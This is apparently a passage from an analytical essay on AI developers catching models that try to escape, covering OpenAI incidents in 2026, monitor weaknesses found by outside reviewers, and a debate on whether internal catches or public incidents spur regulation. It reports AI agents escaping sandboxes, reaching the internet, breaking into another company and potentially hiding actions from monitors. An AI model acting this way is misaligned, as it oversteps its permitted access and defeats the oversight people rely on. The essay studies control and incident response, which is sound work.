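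Outsiders also have little way of checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. It adds that Anthropic had already described the delay, in its stock market listing documents of 26 October, as a way to protect its model weights from theft. The author believes a delay did happen, because a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk.

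### Recognising the problem and carrying on

Carlsmith warned in 2021 that recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and that developers may continue anyway. OpenAI's experience supports the first point. It tightened its security throughout August, but a model still got out in September. OpenAI then ran tests before resuming training, and its agents found more ways to escape sandboxes and reach the internet.

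OpenAI fixed what the tests found. It also says they revealed no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, The Tribune reports. This is encouraging, but there may be harder routes that a more capable model could use. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they reported in October.

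Evidence on Carlsmith's second point is mixed. OpenAI interrupted training twice and gave up a release, so it did more than acknowledge the problem. But the two pauses together lasted only about 25 days, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra between them. Anthropic released new models in September and November while arguing for a slower pace.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slowing AI development but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On this view, catching a model trying to escape is a reason to improve security and perhaps to wait a few weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon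 as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years. More escape attempts might not settle this disagreement, since much of it concerns China and how long alignment research will take.

Faster progress can also more than offset a short delay. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at the doubled rate for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old rate. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, so Anthropic isn't stopping everything.

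Commercial pressure affects smaller promises too. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, which attributes the difference to competition and investors' demands.

### Whether early catches prevent a stronger reaction

Some people doubt that developers should want to catch AIs early. In an online debate with Greenblatt, one critic argued that society responds to harm it can see and pays much less attention to problems that a company finds and fixes in private. Aviation became safe partly because fatal accidents forced governments to act on problems experts already knew about. Good monitoring may prevent the small and medium-sized AI incidents that would have a similar effect, yet still miss the most capable AIs. Accidents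 would then be rarer but more likely to be catastrophic.

The critic would rather have weaker systems cause trouble in public while the trouble is still survivable, and doubts that a company would shut down after catching its own model misbehaving. One of the critic's examples is Sydney, a chatbot persona whose strange behaviour alarmed people outside the AI companies. With better controls, that behaviour might never have become public.

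Greenblatt would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of danger were to avoid looking for it. He argues that most of the dangerous things an AI might do would never become public on their own. If it sabotaged safety research or ran an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, nobody would catch it unless the company did. Escape is the main exception, since an AI that got further before being caught might provoke a stronger reaction. But Greenblatt doesn't expect AIs to cause obvious large-scale harm until they have a plausible chance of taking over, so the survivable disaster the critic is counting on may never happen. He doubts that Sydney did much to prompt a response from society.

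A rough calculation shows what their disagreement depends on. Suppose that without monitoring, an AI has a 5 percent chance of a decisive escape and a 30 percent chance of causing a visible disaster that people survive. Monitoring reduces the chance of escape to 1 percent and the chance of a visible disaster to 5 percent, but adds a 60 percent chance that the company catches the AI internally. A visible disaster leads to strong regulation 50 percent of the time, and an internal catch does so 10 percent of the time. The chance of strong regulation is then 15 percent without monitoring and 8.5 percent with it.

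The critic is right about the public reaction in this example, but the 6.5-point higher chance of strong regulation comes with a 4-point higher risk of a decisive escape. To make up for that, strong regulation would have to lower the later risk of catastrophe by more than about 62 percentage points, which seems like a lot to expect. If internal catches produced strong regulation one time in four instead of one in ten, monitoring would give a 17.5 percent chance of it, and safety and public reaction would not conflict.

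The events of 2026 partly support the critic. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July, and the company responded by letting the test continue or repairing a server. It stopped the research model and paused training only after the agents had broken into another company and that company had told the public. In September, however, OpenAI paused training over an incident that it caught itself and that had done no reported harm. The July incident may have made the company take the September one more seriously. If so, a public incident made later internal catches more valuable.

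The obvious compromise is for companies to catch AIs early and tell people about it. Amodei's proposals for US legislation would require companies to report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News. These reports wouldn't move people as much as a disaster would, but they would inform people outside the company's safety team without anyone having to let an AI escape.

### When catches become routine

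People may also get used to catches. A twentieth escape attempt could look like an ordinary software fault, even though the first is news around the world. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus expects more incidents of this type and complains that people patch AI's problems afterwards. If each patch seems to work, developers could come to see escape attempts as a normal part of training capable models.

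This hadn't clearly happened inside OpenAI by late 2026. The September incident did much less damage than the July one, yet OpenAI responded with a broader pause. But two pauses are too few to establish a trend, and both came at a time of intense public attention.

Bare counts of incidents could make the problem worse, because they rise when monitoring improves. Suppose a company's models attempt 100 escapes one year and the company catches 20. The next year the models attempt 50 and the company catches 40. The reported number doubles even though the true number has halved. Readers might panic about the increase or, after several such years, stop paying attention. The counts would mean more if companies also published how many runs they monitored and how many staged attempts their monitors caught.

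Developers could also decide in advance how they will respond when they catch an AI in the act, so that their response doesn't depend on how alarming the latest incident feels. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this for a single alert. A similar rule for repeated incidents might require a longer pause each time the same kind of behaviour returns after a fix. Staff would have to argue openly for any exception.
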